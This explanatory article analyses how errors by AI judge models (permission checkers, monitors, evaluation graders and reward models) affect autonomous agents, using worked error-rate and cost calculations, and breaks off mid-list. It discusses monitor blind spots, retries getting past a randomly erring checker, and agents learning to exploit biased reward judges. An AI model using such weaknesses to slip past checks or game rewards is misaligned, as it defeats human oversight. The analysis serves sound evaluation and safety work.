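# When the AI judge is wrong: consequences of evaluator errors for autonomous agents

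## What a judging model decides and the two ways it can be wrong

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through tools, without a person directing each step. A coding agent opens files, edits them and runs commands. A customer-service agent looks up an order, checks the refund policy and sends the money. Each action can change something outside the conversation, and the next action builds on the result, so an early mistake can spread. The full record of an agent's steps, tool calls and outputs on one task is its trajectory. What the trajectory reports can differ from the actual outcome. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of a booking agent that ends its transcript by saying the flight is booked. The outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

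A judge is a model whose verdict on an agent's action or result informs a decision. It may be a general-purpose language model with written instructions or a smaller classifier built only for judging. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice and were the first to study it systematically in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, where they used large language models (LLMs) instead of people to rate chat assistants' answers.

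Operators use models for this because people are slow and expensive, and agents produce a lot to read. A long coding session can contain hundreds of tool calls, and a developer comparing two agents may have thousands of trajectories to grade. Ordinary code, such as a test suite, can do some of the grading quickly and cheaply, but Anthropic notes that such checks can reject valid answers that take an unexpected form. Model judges can handle open-ended work at scale, but their verdicts can vary from one run to the next, and they need calibration against human graders.

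### Where a verdict becomes a decision

A judging model's verdict has an effect only when a person or program acts on it. This commonly happens in four ways, and the same mistake has different consequences in each.

A permission checker is a judge that allows or blocks a proposed action before it runs, and software acts on its verdict without human review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker that replaces the human who would otherwise click "approve" in the company's coding agent. When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal, the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user; if there is no user to ask, it ends the process. A wrong block therefore usually leads to one retry, while a wrong approval takes effect immediately. In August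 2026, Anthropic extended auto mode to every user on several plans who had not chosen another default (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

Other judges read the trajectory after the agent has acted and raise an alarm if they find a problem. OpenAI runs such a monitor on its internal coding agents, and IT Brief Australia reported in March 2026 that safety and security staff review the conversations it escalates. People can act on the judge's verdict or overrule it, but by then they can only contain or undo any damage. Reviewers can catch false alarms because they see what the judge flagged, but they may never see a session it passed in error.

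To choose which version of an agent to release, a developer has the old and new versions attempt the same tasks, has the judge mark every attempt, and compares the two pass rates. Any single verdict therefore matters little. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) describes software teams that increasingly use this method to decide whether to ship. A manager acts on the pass rates, or an automated pipeline does if the team has set a threshold. If the pass rates favor the worse version, every user gets it.

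The last arrangement is training, where the algorithm itself acts on the judge's verdict. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behavior more likely. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, describe the usual method. The model produces several responses to one prompt, a checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. Responses that beat the average become more probable. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate screens, explains that a judge can supply the reward when a task is too ambiguous for fixed rules. If the judge gives a failure a 1, the agent will repeat that failure more often, even if no person has ever looked at it.

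Sometimes a judge's verdict has no effect because the system doesn't use it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe a food-ordering agent whose judge scored each conversation on three qualities. The gate that passed or failed conversations did not use those scores, and failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a hard-coded rule.

### False approval and false rejection

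A judge with two possible verdicts can be wrong in two ways. In a false approval, it passes an action or result that it should have stopped or failed. In a false rejection, it stops or fails one that was acceptable.

Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, and careful reviewers later establish that 20 of them were unacceptable. The numbers are invented.

| | Judge approves | Judge stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
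| Acceptable action | 72 | 8 (false rejections) | 80 |
| Unacceptable action | 5 (false approvals) | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 77 | 23 | 100 |

The false-approval rate is the share of unacceptable actions that the judge approves, here 5 out of 20, or 25%. The false-rejection rate is the share of acceptable actions that it stops, here 8 out of 80, or 10%. The denominators are easy to get wrong. Dividing the 5 false approvals by all 100 actions gives 5%, which mostly reflects how many of the actions were harmless. Dividing them by the 77 approved actions gives 6.5%, which is useful as a separate measure of how many approved actions were unacceptable.

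The Youden index combines the two rates:

$$J = 1 - \text{false-approval rate} - \text{false-rejection rate} = 1 - 0.25 - 0.10 = 0.65$$

Youden (1950), in *Index for rating diagnostic tests*, proposed J as a way for doctors to compare imperfect tests. A perfect judge scores 1. A judge that approves everything has a false-approval rate of 100% and a false-rejection rate of zero, so it scores 0, as does a coin toss. A negative score means that reversing every verdict would improve the judge. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend a rescaled version, (J + 1)/2, which is 0.825 for the judge in the table.

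The index weights both error rates equally, but operators often should not. A judge that wrongly approves 5% of unacceptable actions and wrongly stops 30% of acceptable ones also scores 0.65. Most people would choose that judge over the one in the table to guard a production database, but they would probably find it too disruptive for an agent that fixes spelling in drafts.

### "False positive" has two opposite meanings

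The terms "false positive" and "false negative" are easy to misread in research on judges. "Positive" refers to whatever the classifier is meant to detect, which is danger for some judges and success for others, so the same term can describe opposite mistakes.

For Anthropic's permission checker, a false positive is a harmless action that the checker blocks, which is an annoyance. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a classifier that screens prompts for unsafe content, uses the term the same way. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, uses it for the opposite mistake, in which the judge accepts an incorrect solution as correct and the failure goes undetected.

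| Term | If the judge looks for danger or defects | If the judge looks for success |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | Needless block or alarm (false rejection) | Failure passed as a success (false approval) |
| False negative | Danger or defect missed (false approval) | Success marked as a failure (false rejection) |
| Sensitivity | 1 − false-approval rate | 1 − false-rejection rate |
| Specificity | 1 − false-rejection rate | 1 − false-approval rate |
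| Works that use it | Anthropic, *GLiGuard*, Zhang and colleagues | *SLMJury*, Gupta and Joshi, Li |

Readers cannot tell from the label "LLM-as-a-judge" which meaning of "false negative" applies. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses that label for a model that screens for malicious requests, so a false negative there is a missed attack. The judge in the food-ordering study assesses quality, yet its false negatives are also missed defects. The only safe approach is to check which outcome each work codes as 1, the positive class.

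The Youden index stays the same when the "positive" and "negative" labels are swapped, which is one reason Collot and colleagues favor it. Precision, the share of "positive" verdicts that are right, changes with the labels. For the judge in the table, it is 65% if "positive" means dangerous (15 of 23) and 94% if "positive" means acceptable (72 of 77).

### Base rates, and what counts as the right answer

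The base rate is the share of all cases that are actually unacceptable. It was 20% in the table, and for many real dangers it is much lower. If the same judge, with the same error rates, reviews 1,000 actions of which only 20 are unacceptable, it still wrongly approves 5 of the 20. But it also wrongly blocks 98 of the 980 acceptable actions, so only 15 of its 113 blocks are correct. Its Youden index is still 0.65, but someone reviewing its blocks would find it much less trustworthy than before.

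Low base rates also make judges look better than they are. This judge's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right, is about 90% on the 1,000 actions, but a judge that approved every action without examining it would reach 98%.

The same thing happens with agreement between a judge and human raters, which Zhang and colleagues point out is how researchers usually report a judge's reliability. Suppose 1,000 results contain 30 failures, and human raters label every result correctly. A judge that passes all 970 good results but catches only 6 of the failures agrees with the humans 97.6% of the time, because most of the results are good, even though it misses 80% of the failures.

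Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that subtracts the agreement two raters would reach by chance. It helps, but Collot and colleagues object that kappa also changes with the base rate. For the judge in the table, kappa is 0.62 when 20% of actions are unacceptable and 0.20 when 2% are. Collot and colleagues add that agreement measures consistency between two sources of labels rather than correctness.

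Human raters also disagree with each other. Researchers tend to pool the raters' votes into one label and compare the judge with that. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that on contested cases this often makes a judge appear to match or beat people. When raters split, an individual rater doesn't match the pooled label very often, so a judge can do as well as a person even if its own agreement with the label is low.

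All of these rates depend on a reference label, the verdict that testers take as correct when they test a judge. The label can come from running a program's tests, from the final state of a database, or from experts who read the trajectory. Li treats tests and database states as reference standards rather than ground truth, which seems right. Anthropic reports that one of its models found a loophole in the airline's policy during a simulated flight-booking task. The solution was better for the user but failed the test as written, so a judge that approved the trajectory would have been marked wrong.

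The reference label can also cover less than the judge was asked to check. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), the label recorded only whether an answer repeated one planted falsehood, while the judge had to flag any factual error against the source text. If an answer avoided the planted falsehood but made a different error, a correct flag counted as a mistake. *GLiGuard* notes that whether a prompt is unsafe is partly a matter of opinion and that some reference labels are debatable. A measured error rate therefore mixes the judge's mistakes with errors in the labels, and a person has to review the disagreements to separate them.

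### Bias and noise

Two judges with the same error rate can still differ in an important way, which is whether their errors are noise or bias. Noise is random error, meaning that once the true label of a case is known, nothing else about the case helps to predict whether the judge will get it wrong. Bias is error that tends to go in one direction.

Some judges favor one verdict. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes judges with "agreeableness bias", which reliably confirm valid work but often fail to reject invalid work. Other judges favor features that have little to do with the work's quality. Zheng and colleagues discuss position bias (a preference for an answer in a particular position, such as the first), verbosity bias (a preference for longer answers) and self-enhancement bias (a preference for the judge's own output).

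Noise is easier to correct than bias. An operator can collect several independent verdicts and take the majority, which helps as long as each verdict is more likely to be right than wrong. A majority vote doesn't correct a bias that all the voters share. The difference between noise and bias is greatest in training. Gupta and Joshi observe that an agent can learn to trigger an error that depends on some property of its response, such as a format or a keyword, but not a random error.

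Even random errors need not cancel out when someone adds up the verdicts. The judge in the table approved 77 actions when 80 were acceptable, so it made the agent look slightly worse than it was. If an agent has only 40 acceptable actions in 100, the same judge will approve 36 of those and 15 of the other 60, for a total of 51, which makes the agent look much better than it is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the share of acceptable actions at which the errors cancel out as the false-approval rate divided by the sum of the two error rates. For this judge, that share is about 71%. On average, agents below that level get too high a score and agents above it get too low a one, even though the judge's error rates are the same for every agent.

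## Calculations of harm when an agent takes many actions

A permission checker judges one action at a time, but the operator bears the combined effect of its errors. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions that reach the checker, and 1 in 1,000 is harmful (an invented base rate). The checker's false-approval rate is 17% and its false-rejection rate is 0.4%, the rates Anthropic measured for its Claude Code checker.

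Of the 10,000 actions, 10 are harmful and 9,990 are acceptable. On average, the judge approves 1.7 of the harmful ones and stops the other 8.3. It also blocks 40 acceptable actions. That makes about 48 blocks, of which only 17% are right. (It is a coincidence that this equals the false-approval rate.)

### Why most blocks are wrong

Bayes' rule gives the share of blocks that are right, where *r* is the base rate, *m* the false-approval rate and *f* the false-rejection rate:

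$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{blocked}) = \frac{r(1-m)}{r(1-m) + (1-r)f}$$

If the false-rejection rate *f* rises by one percentage point, to 1.4%, the judge blocks 140 acceptable actions instead of 40, and the share of its blocks that are correct falls from 17% to about 6%. If the false-approval rate *m* rises by one point instead, the share stays at 17%. An increase in *f* has a larger effect because *f* applies to the 9,990 acceptable actions and *m* only to the 10 harmful ones. With *f* at 0.4%, even a judge that caught all ten harmful actions would be correct in only 20% of its blocks.

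The same problem arose in computer security long before language models. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them caused by intruders. If a detector caught every intrusion, only about 2% of its alarms would be real at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, compared with 66% at a rate of 1 in 100,000. Changing the detection rate has a much smaller effect. At the lower false-alarm rate, 58% of alarms would still be real if the detector caught only 70% of intrusions.

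A one-point rise is realistic. *CURA* (2026), which describes an alarm system for agents that operate computers, reports that the false-alarm rate tripled when the same alarm threshold was applied to a more advanced agent. In the example, tripling the false-rejection rate to 1.2% would leave 6.5% of blocks correct. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that 39.4% to 57.9% of alarms from mainstream agent monitors concerned safe trajectories. That share would be higher wherever unsafe trajectories are rarer than in the paper's test data. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) presents a detector for agent runs that fail without an error message. Based on the same arithmetic, the paper recommends using the detector to decide which runs people should review first, not to replace the review.

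An operator can also raise the base rate by keeping harmless actions away from the judge. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this for its coding agent, Codex. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 ran inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent can do little damage, and only 720 went to the judge. If all ten harmful actions in the example were among 720 actions sent to the judge, it would block about 3 harmless actions instead of 40, and 75% of its blocks would be correct. It would still approve 1.7 harmful actions.

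A judge can be useful even if only a small share of the actions it blocks are harmful. This judge lowers the share of harmful actions from 1 in 1,000 before judging to about 1 in 5,900 among the actions it approves.

### The chance that at least one harmful action runs

For any single action, the chance that it is harmful and the judge approves it is *rm*, or 0.001 × 0.17 = 0.00017. The chance that this doesn't happen is 1 − *rm*. If the actions are independent, the chance that it never happens in *n* actions is that number multiplied by itself *n* times, so

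$$P(\text{at least one false approval}) = 1 - (1 - rm)^n$$

This comes to 1.7% for 100 actions, 16% for 1,000 and 82% for 10,000. It passes 50% at about 4,100 actions.

When the chance that at least one harmful action runs is small, it is close to *nrm*, so halving the judge's false-approval rate roughly halves it. As the agent takes more actions, halving the rate reduces the chance by a smaller proportion. Over 10,000 actions, it cuts the chance only from 82% to 57%, although it still halves the average number of harmful actions that run, from 1.7 to 0.85. The average is more useful for an agent that works for months, because at least one harmful action is almost certain to run at either rate.

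Needless blocks accumulate much faster. The chance of at least one needless block across 1,000 actions is 98%. That is why *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines false-alarm risk as the chance that a safe sequence triggers an alarm at any step.

### Independence and blind spots

The formula requires that one harmful action doesn't make another more likely, and that a miss on one action doesn't predict a miss on the next. If errors cluster, the average is still 1.7, but the chance of at least one missed harmful action can change a great deal.

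*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) measured this kind of clustering in false alarms. Its detector reads a model's internal activity to predict when an agent is about to leak a secret, and Raghav set it to flag 5% of benign calls to the model. Episodes in which the agent never leaked had a median of 23 scored calls. If the flags had been independent, about 69% of those episodes would have had at least one. The actual figure was 59%, because the flags tended to fall in the same episodes.

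A fixed blind spot is the extreme case. Suppose the ten harmful actions are all of one kind, such as overwriting a shared code branch after a user asks for a tidy-up. If the judge misses 17% of harmful actions at random, the chance that it approves at least one of the ten is 84%. If it instead always misses 17% of the kinds of harmful action and always catches the rest, its measured false-approval rate is still 17% and the average number of harmful approvals is still 1.7. But there is now an 83% chance that it approves none of the ten and a 17% chance that it approves all of them.

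Whether a blind spot is worse than independent errors depends on whether the damage accumulates. If the first overwrite destroys everything of value, the blind spot is better because it lowers the chance of any loss at all. If each action adds to the damage, the average loss is equal, but a blind spot concentrates the losses, and an operator who could absorb one or two may not survive ten. If many companies use the same judge, a blind spot also exposes all of them to the same instruction.

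If the judge's misses are random, an agent that proposes the same harmful action three times has a 43% chance of getting it approved at least once. Retrying a blocked action doesn't help when the misses come from a fixed blind spot, because the judge will block it every time.

Real judges probably fall between the two. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as the user's consent. The false-approval rate may therefore be well above 17% for users who often give loosely worded instructions, and may be lower for those who spell out each permission.

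### The cost rule

Error rates alone can't settle whether an action should run. Let *p* be the probability that the action is harmful, *L* the loss if a harmful action runs, and *B* the cost of a needless block, and suppose that correct verdicts cost nothing. Approving the action then costs *pL* on average, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*B*. Blocking is cheaper when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to

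$$p > \frac{B}{B+L}$$

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general version, which also includes the costs and benefits of correct decisions. Elkan notes that a bank can therefore be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

Suppose a needless block costs $5, for a few minutes of someone's time, and a harmful action costs $50,000. The operator should then block any action whose probability of harm is above 5/50,005, or about 0.01%, even if the action is 99.9% likely to be harmless. For an action that could lose at most $1, the threshold is 83%. Elkan points out that costs can differ from case to case, so one threshold for everything an agent does will be wrong for many of its actions.

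Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for electronic signals, gives the same rule in terms of evidence. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, present a formula that Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived in 1954. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the action is harmful, divided by the probability of seeing it if the action is acceptable. When correct verdicts cost nothing, the operator should block if that ratio exceeds

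$$S = \frac{1-r}{r} \times \frac{B}{L}$$

In the example, *S* is 999 × 0.0001, or about 0.1. The judge approves 17% of harmful actions and 99.6% of acceptable ones, so an approval has a likelihood ratio of 0.17. This is above *S*, so under these assumptions the operator shouldn't let an action run just because this judge approved it.

Following the judge costs more in total than blocking every action. If the operator follows the judge, the 1.7 harmful approvals cost $85,000 and the 40 needless blocks cost $200. Blocking all 10,000 actions costs $49,950. Following the judge would cost less only if its false-approval rate were below about 10%.

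The conclusion depends heavily on the invented base rate. Ling and Sheng (2008) observe in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* that base rates and losses are interchangeable, so doubling the share of harmful cases has the same effect as doubling the loss from each. If only 1 action in 2,000 were harmful, *S* would be about 0.2, and the judge's approval would be good enough.

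### How a tiny bias reverses a decision

Some judges report a probability of harm, and the system blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.0001 and the judge reports 0.00005 for an action whose true probability of harm is 0.0005. The action runs, with an expected loss of $25, when blocking it would have cost $5. The judge's estimate was off by less than a twentieth of a percentage point, but the error cost $20 on average, or $200,000 over 10,000 such actions.

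Much larger errors can cost nothing. If the true probability is 0.02 and the judge reports 0.5, it is off by 48 points, but blocking is correct either way. An error matters only if the threshold lies between the report and the truth, and it then costs

$$(B + L) \times |p - p^*|$$

where *p\** is the threshold. Since the threshold lies between the two, the cost can't exceed the size of the error times (*B* + *L*). For the bias above, that limit is $22.50 per action. If a harmful action cost $50 instead of $50,000, it would be 2.5 cents.

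The bias is tiny in absolute terms, but the judge still understated the risk tenfold. Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose this error. If 1,000 actions each have a 0.0005 chance of causing harm, there is a 61% chance that none of them does. A tester would need to run about 6,000 actions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful action.

Imperfect estimates can still lead to good decisions if ordinary code makes them. Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Bellman Language Models*, asked a language model to estimate the probabilities in a simulated coding task for which they knew the true values. A standard algorithm chose moves as well with the model's estimates as with the true values. The model did worse when it chose the moves itself.

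Telling a judge how bad each kind of mistake is and letting it decide can also change the probability it reports. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) showed four AI code reviewers 720 patches, half of which failed their tests. Some prompts said both mistakes were equally bad. Others said accepting a failing patch was ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, which puts the threshold at 1/11. The patches were identical, so the probabilities should not have changed, but they moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average. Much of this was ordinary variation between runs. The remaining change was 2 to 7 points, and for one reviewer it could have been chance.

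The reviewers' decisions also got worse under the tenfold penalty, incurring between 1.4 and 3.7 penalty units per issue, when rejecting every patch would have incurred 1. Kudum and colleagues then had code apply the same threshold to the probabilities from the equal-penalty prompts. This reduced the total to between 1.0 and 1.13 units per issue, because the code rejected nearly every patch. As in the $50,000 example, the judges were too inaccurate for their approvals to be worth acting on when a wrong approval carried such a large penalty.

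Models may not apply the threshold they are given, either. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares the thresholds that models were told to use with the ones their choices implied. The strongest model followed its instructions most closely. Both studies support asking the judge only for a probability and applying the threshold in code.

### When small errors have large effects

The results for the same judge and the same 10,000 actions vary greatly with the loss from a harmful action. A needless block costs $5 in every case.

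| Loss per harmful action | Approve everything | Follow the judge | Block everything | Cost of one more point of false approvals | Cost of one more point of false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $200 | $234 | $49,950 | $2 | $500 |
| $5,000 | $50,000 | $8,700 | $49,950 | $500 | $500 |
| $50,000 | $500,000 | $85,200 | $49,950 | $5,000 | $500 |

If each harmful action causes a $50,000 loss, one extra percentage point of false approvals adds an average of 0.1 harmful actions and costs $5,000. If the loss is $20, the extra point costs $2, and the judge isn't worth running because its needless blocks cost more than the harm it prevents. Whether small errors have large effects therefore depends on the action, even for one judge with fixed error rates.

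Which row applies often depends on whether someone can undo the action. A bad edit to a file under version control, which keeps earlier copies, may waste only the few minutes it takes to restore an earlier version. For this reason, Claude Code lets its agent edit files inside the project without consulting the judge. Deleting a production database with no backup belongs in the bottom row or below it.

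Irreversible actions appear to be rare. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents and marked 0.8% as irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). At that rate, 80 of the 10,000 actions would be irreversible. If those 80 were no more likely to be harmful than the rest, the judge would approve an irreversible harmful action about once in 74 batches of 10,000. If all ten harmful actions were irreversible, it would approve an average of 1.7 per batch. The second figure is probably closer for a permission checker, because deletions and outgoing messages are the kinds of actions it is given to review. Anthropic cautions that a single error among the rare high-risk actions can have significant consequences.

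The harm from a needless block depends on what the agent does next. In OpenAI's snapshot, the judge denied 7 of the 720 actions it reviewed. The agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of those denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. If a retry costs a few cents of computing time, even 140 needless blocks cost little, so the operator can use a judge that blocks far more readily. Stopping the agent outright does more harm. In the *CURA* experiments, ending every run that triggered an alarm cut the share of tasks fully solved from 80.3% to 72.3%. The developers avoided this loss by handing flagged runs over instead.

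An agent can also run out of retries. At a false-rejection rate of 0.4%, needless blocks alone would reach Claude Code's limit of twenty per session after about 5,000 judged actions, or after about 1,400 at a rate of 1.4%.

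## Calculations of how judge errors change which agent is released

Which agent is released depends on how much the judge's errors change each agent's pass rate, and on whether they change both rates in the same way.

Let *p* be the share of tasks an agent really completes, *a* the share of those successes that the judge passes (one minus the false-rejection rate), and *f* the false-approval rate. (In the permission-checker formulas above, *f* stood for the false-rejection rate.) The successes that the judge passes make up *ap* of all tasks, and the failures that it passes make up *f*(1 − *p*). Together they give the judged success rate:

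$$q = ap + f(1-p) = f + (a-f)p$$

The judged rate plotted against *p* is a straight line. It starts at *f* because the judge marks that fraction of failures as successes, even for an agent that fails every task. Its slope, *a* − *f*, is the Youden index. If *a* is 0.90 and *f* is 0.20, an agent that completes 60% of its tasks gets a judged rate of 62%.

### Recovering the true rate

Anyone who knows the two error rates can solve the equation for *p*:

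$$p = \frac{q-f}{a-f}$$

*Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) gave this correction for medical surveys, where the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease. Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) corrects an estimate of HIV prevalence for test errors. In an East African health study, 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. An earlier study had found that the test detected 94.1% of infections and correctly gave negative results to 96.9% of uninfected people. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, less than half the raw figure. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the earlier study included only 32 uninfected people.

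The correction fails when *a* − *f* is zero. The judge then passes failures at the same rate as successes, so every agent gets the same judged rate and the verdicts contain no information about *p*. One example is a judge that passes everything, which is one way a live gate can report zero failures.

When the judge's Youden index (its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, *f*) is near zero, the formula for the corrected success rate greatly magnifies any error in the judge's pass rate, *q*. A one-point error in *q* becomes 1.4 points at an index of 0.7 and 10 points at 0.1. The formula can also give an impossible result. If the judge passes 15% of an agent's work, *f* is assumed to be 20%, and the index is 0.7, the corrected success rate is −7%. Unless sampling noise explains the negative result, the assumed error rates are wrong for this agent.

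### Equal error rates only shrink the difference

If the judge has the same error rates for both agents, *f* cancels when one judged rate is subtracted from the other:

$$q_{\text{new}} - q_{\text{old}} = (a-f)(p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}})$$

If a judge has a Youden index of 0.7, a true gain of 4 points appears as 2.8. Collot and colleagues describe such a judge as a linear filter. The better agent still scores higher on average, but the gap shrinks while the sampling noise stays about the same, so the developer needs roughly twice as many tasks to detect the gain (1/0.7² ≈ 2).

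### How a worse agent comes out ahead

Now suppose the judge's errors are agent-dependent, meaning that its error rates differ according to which agent produced the work. The old agent completes 60% of its tasks, with *a* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.20, so its judged rate is 62%. The new agent is worse and completes 58%. The judge recognizes its successes equally well, but its failures are more convincing, and *f* rises to 0.30:

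$$q_{\text{new}} = 0.30 + 0.60 \times 0.58 = 0.648$$

The new agent appears 2.8 points better when it is really 2 points worse, so the comparison is off by 4.8 points. Running more tasks narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct this error.

Li separates the judged difference into two parts:

$$q_{\text{new}} - q_{\text{old}} = J_{\text{old}}(p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}) + d$$

$$d = (a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}})\,p_{\text{new}} + (f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}})(1 - p_{\text{new}})$$

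The first part is the true difference after shrinkage, here 0.7 × (−2) = −1.4 points. The second, *d*, is the agent-dependent part, here 0.10 × 0.42 = 4.2 points. The ranking reverses when *d* has the opposite sign to the true difference and is larger in absolute value than the shrunken difference.

For a true loss of 2 points, a rise in *f* from 20% to just over 23% is enough, while a loss of 10 points would require a rise to 34%. Small changes in the judge's error rates are therefore most dangerous when two agents perform almost equally well, as successive versions of an agent often do.

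### Why one judge has different error rates for different agents

A judge's error rates can differ between agents even when the agents' identities are hidden. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, point out that a judge reads trajectories, and that different agents produce different kinds. Suppose a judge passes 95% of successes with short trajectories but only 40% of those with long ones. If 80% of one agent's successes have short trajectories, the judge passes 84% of its successes. If the share is 20% for another agent, the judge passes 51%. With a true success rate of 60% for both and the same *f*, the first agent appears about 20 points better.

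Ameur and colleagues show that a majority vote can widen this false gap, because it lowers any accuracy below one half. With three independent verdicts per trajectory, an accuracy of 95% rises to 99% and one of 40% falls to 35%, so the gap grows from 20 points to 23. Using different judges may not help either. *GAUGE* (2026), a study of judges for customer-service and similar agents, reports that averaging four judges gave an error rate of 31% on closely matched pairs, the same as the best single judge.

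A judge can rank the worse agent higher even if it treats both agents identically on every task. Suppose the new agent solves 10 of 100 tasks that the old one failed and fails 6 that the old one solved, for a true gain of 4 points. Li shows that only these 16 tasks affect the judged difference on average. If the judge's Youden index is 0.4 on the 10 gained tasks and 0.8 on the 6 lost ones, the judged change is 10 × 0.4 − 6 × 0.8 = −0.8 points. The improvement looks like a slight decline because the newly solved tasks are harder to judge.

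A judge that is weaker than the agents can reverse a whole ranking. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves this for judges that grade yes/no questions against their own answers. Suppose the judge answers 84 of 100 questions correctly. Agent A answers those 84 and 4 others correctly, while agent B answers those 84 and 10 others correctly. On the 16 questions the judge gets wrong, agents receive credit only if they give the same wrong answer. Agent A, with 88 correct answers, therefore scores 96, and agent B, with 94, scores 90.

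### Reusing the old agent's error rates

Measuring a judge's error rates requires human labels, so a developer may measure them on the old agent's work and reuse them for the new agent. Lee and colleagues state that this assumes the judge's pass rate for true successes is the same for both agents, and so is its pass rate for true failures. If that holds, the correction for judge errors works even when the new agent succeeds much more or less often than the old one.

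In the example, it doesn't hold. Correcting the new agent's judged rate with the old agent's error rates gives

$$\frac{0.648 - 0.20}{0.90 - 0.20} = 0.64$$

The old agent's corrected rate is 0.60, which matches its true rate, so the new agent now appears 4 points better. The error in the comparison has grown from 4.8 points to 6.0.

The general result follows from Li's two parts. Subtracting *f*<sub>old</sub> from the new agent's judged rate leaves *J*<sub>old</sub>*p*<sub>new</sub> + *d*, and dividing by *J*<sub>old</sub> gives

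$$\hat{p}_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{new}} + \frac{d}{J_{\text{old}}}$$

The correction undoes the shrinkage, but it also divides the agent-dependent part by the old Youden index, which here increases it from 4.2 points to 4.2/0.7 = 6.0. Li found that reusing error rates also made comparisons of real coding agents worse.

The next table compares three possible new agents with the same old agent. In every case *a* is 0.90.

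| New agent | True difference (points) | Judged difference | Difference after reused correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 64%, *f* = 20% | +4.0 | +2.8 | +4.0 |
| *p* = 58%, *f* = 30% | −2.0 | +2.8 | +4.0 |
| *p* = 80%, *f* = 22% | +20.0 | +14.4 | +20.6 |

The judge passes 64.8% of the work from each of the first two agents, although one is better than the old agent and the other is worse. No formula that uses only the pass rate and the old error rates can distinguish them, so the developer needs labels on each new agent's own work. Reusing the old error rates does help with the third agent, where the true gain is large and the judge's error rates have barely changed. It reduces the error from 5.6 points to 0.6.

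*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that any method that uses one set of error rates for two models, and gets the difference right when their rates really are equal, must divide the judged difference by the Youden index. When the index is positive, this widens the gap but never changes which model looks better, so no method of this kind can correct a wrong ranking.

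Fiedler tested this on two language models' answers to multiple-choice questions, which are simpler to grade than agent trajectories. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a Youden index of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's.

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
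| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Error rates measured on Qwen, used for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Measuring separate error rates removed the confident mistake but produced an interval too wide to use. PPI++, which relies more on the human labels when the judge is poor, got the direction of the gap right but overstated its size, and its interval missed the true value. Fiedler concludes that when a judge is this weak, people should distrust every estimate.

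A shared correction can mislead even when the two Youden indices look similar. On math questions, the data were consistent with equal indices, and the two models were within 0.3 points of each other, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler advises evaluators to publish the judge's error rates for each model, with intervals, and to make weaker claims when the rates are poor or far apart.

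### Auditing a random sample

A random audit avoids reused error rates altogether. People check a random sample of the new agent's own trajectories, and their labels correct the judge's total. It works as follows:

1. For every trajectory, make a guess *g*, between 0 and 1, at whether the agent succeeded. This can be the judge's verdict, or a probability from a model that also uses features such as the trajectory's length.
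2. Choose trajectories for human review at random, each with a known probability *π*.
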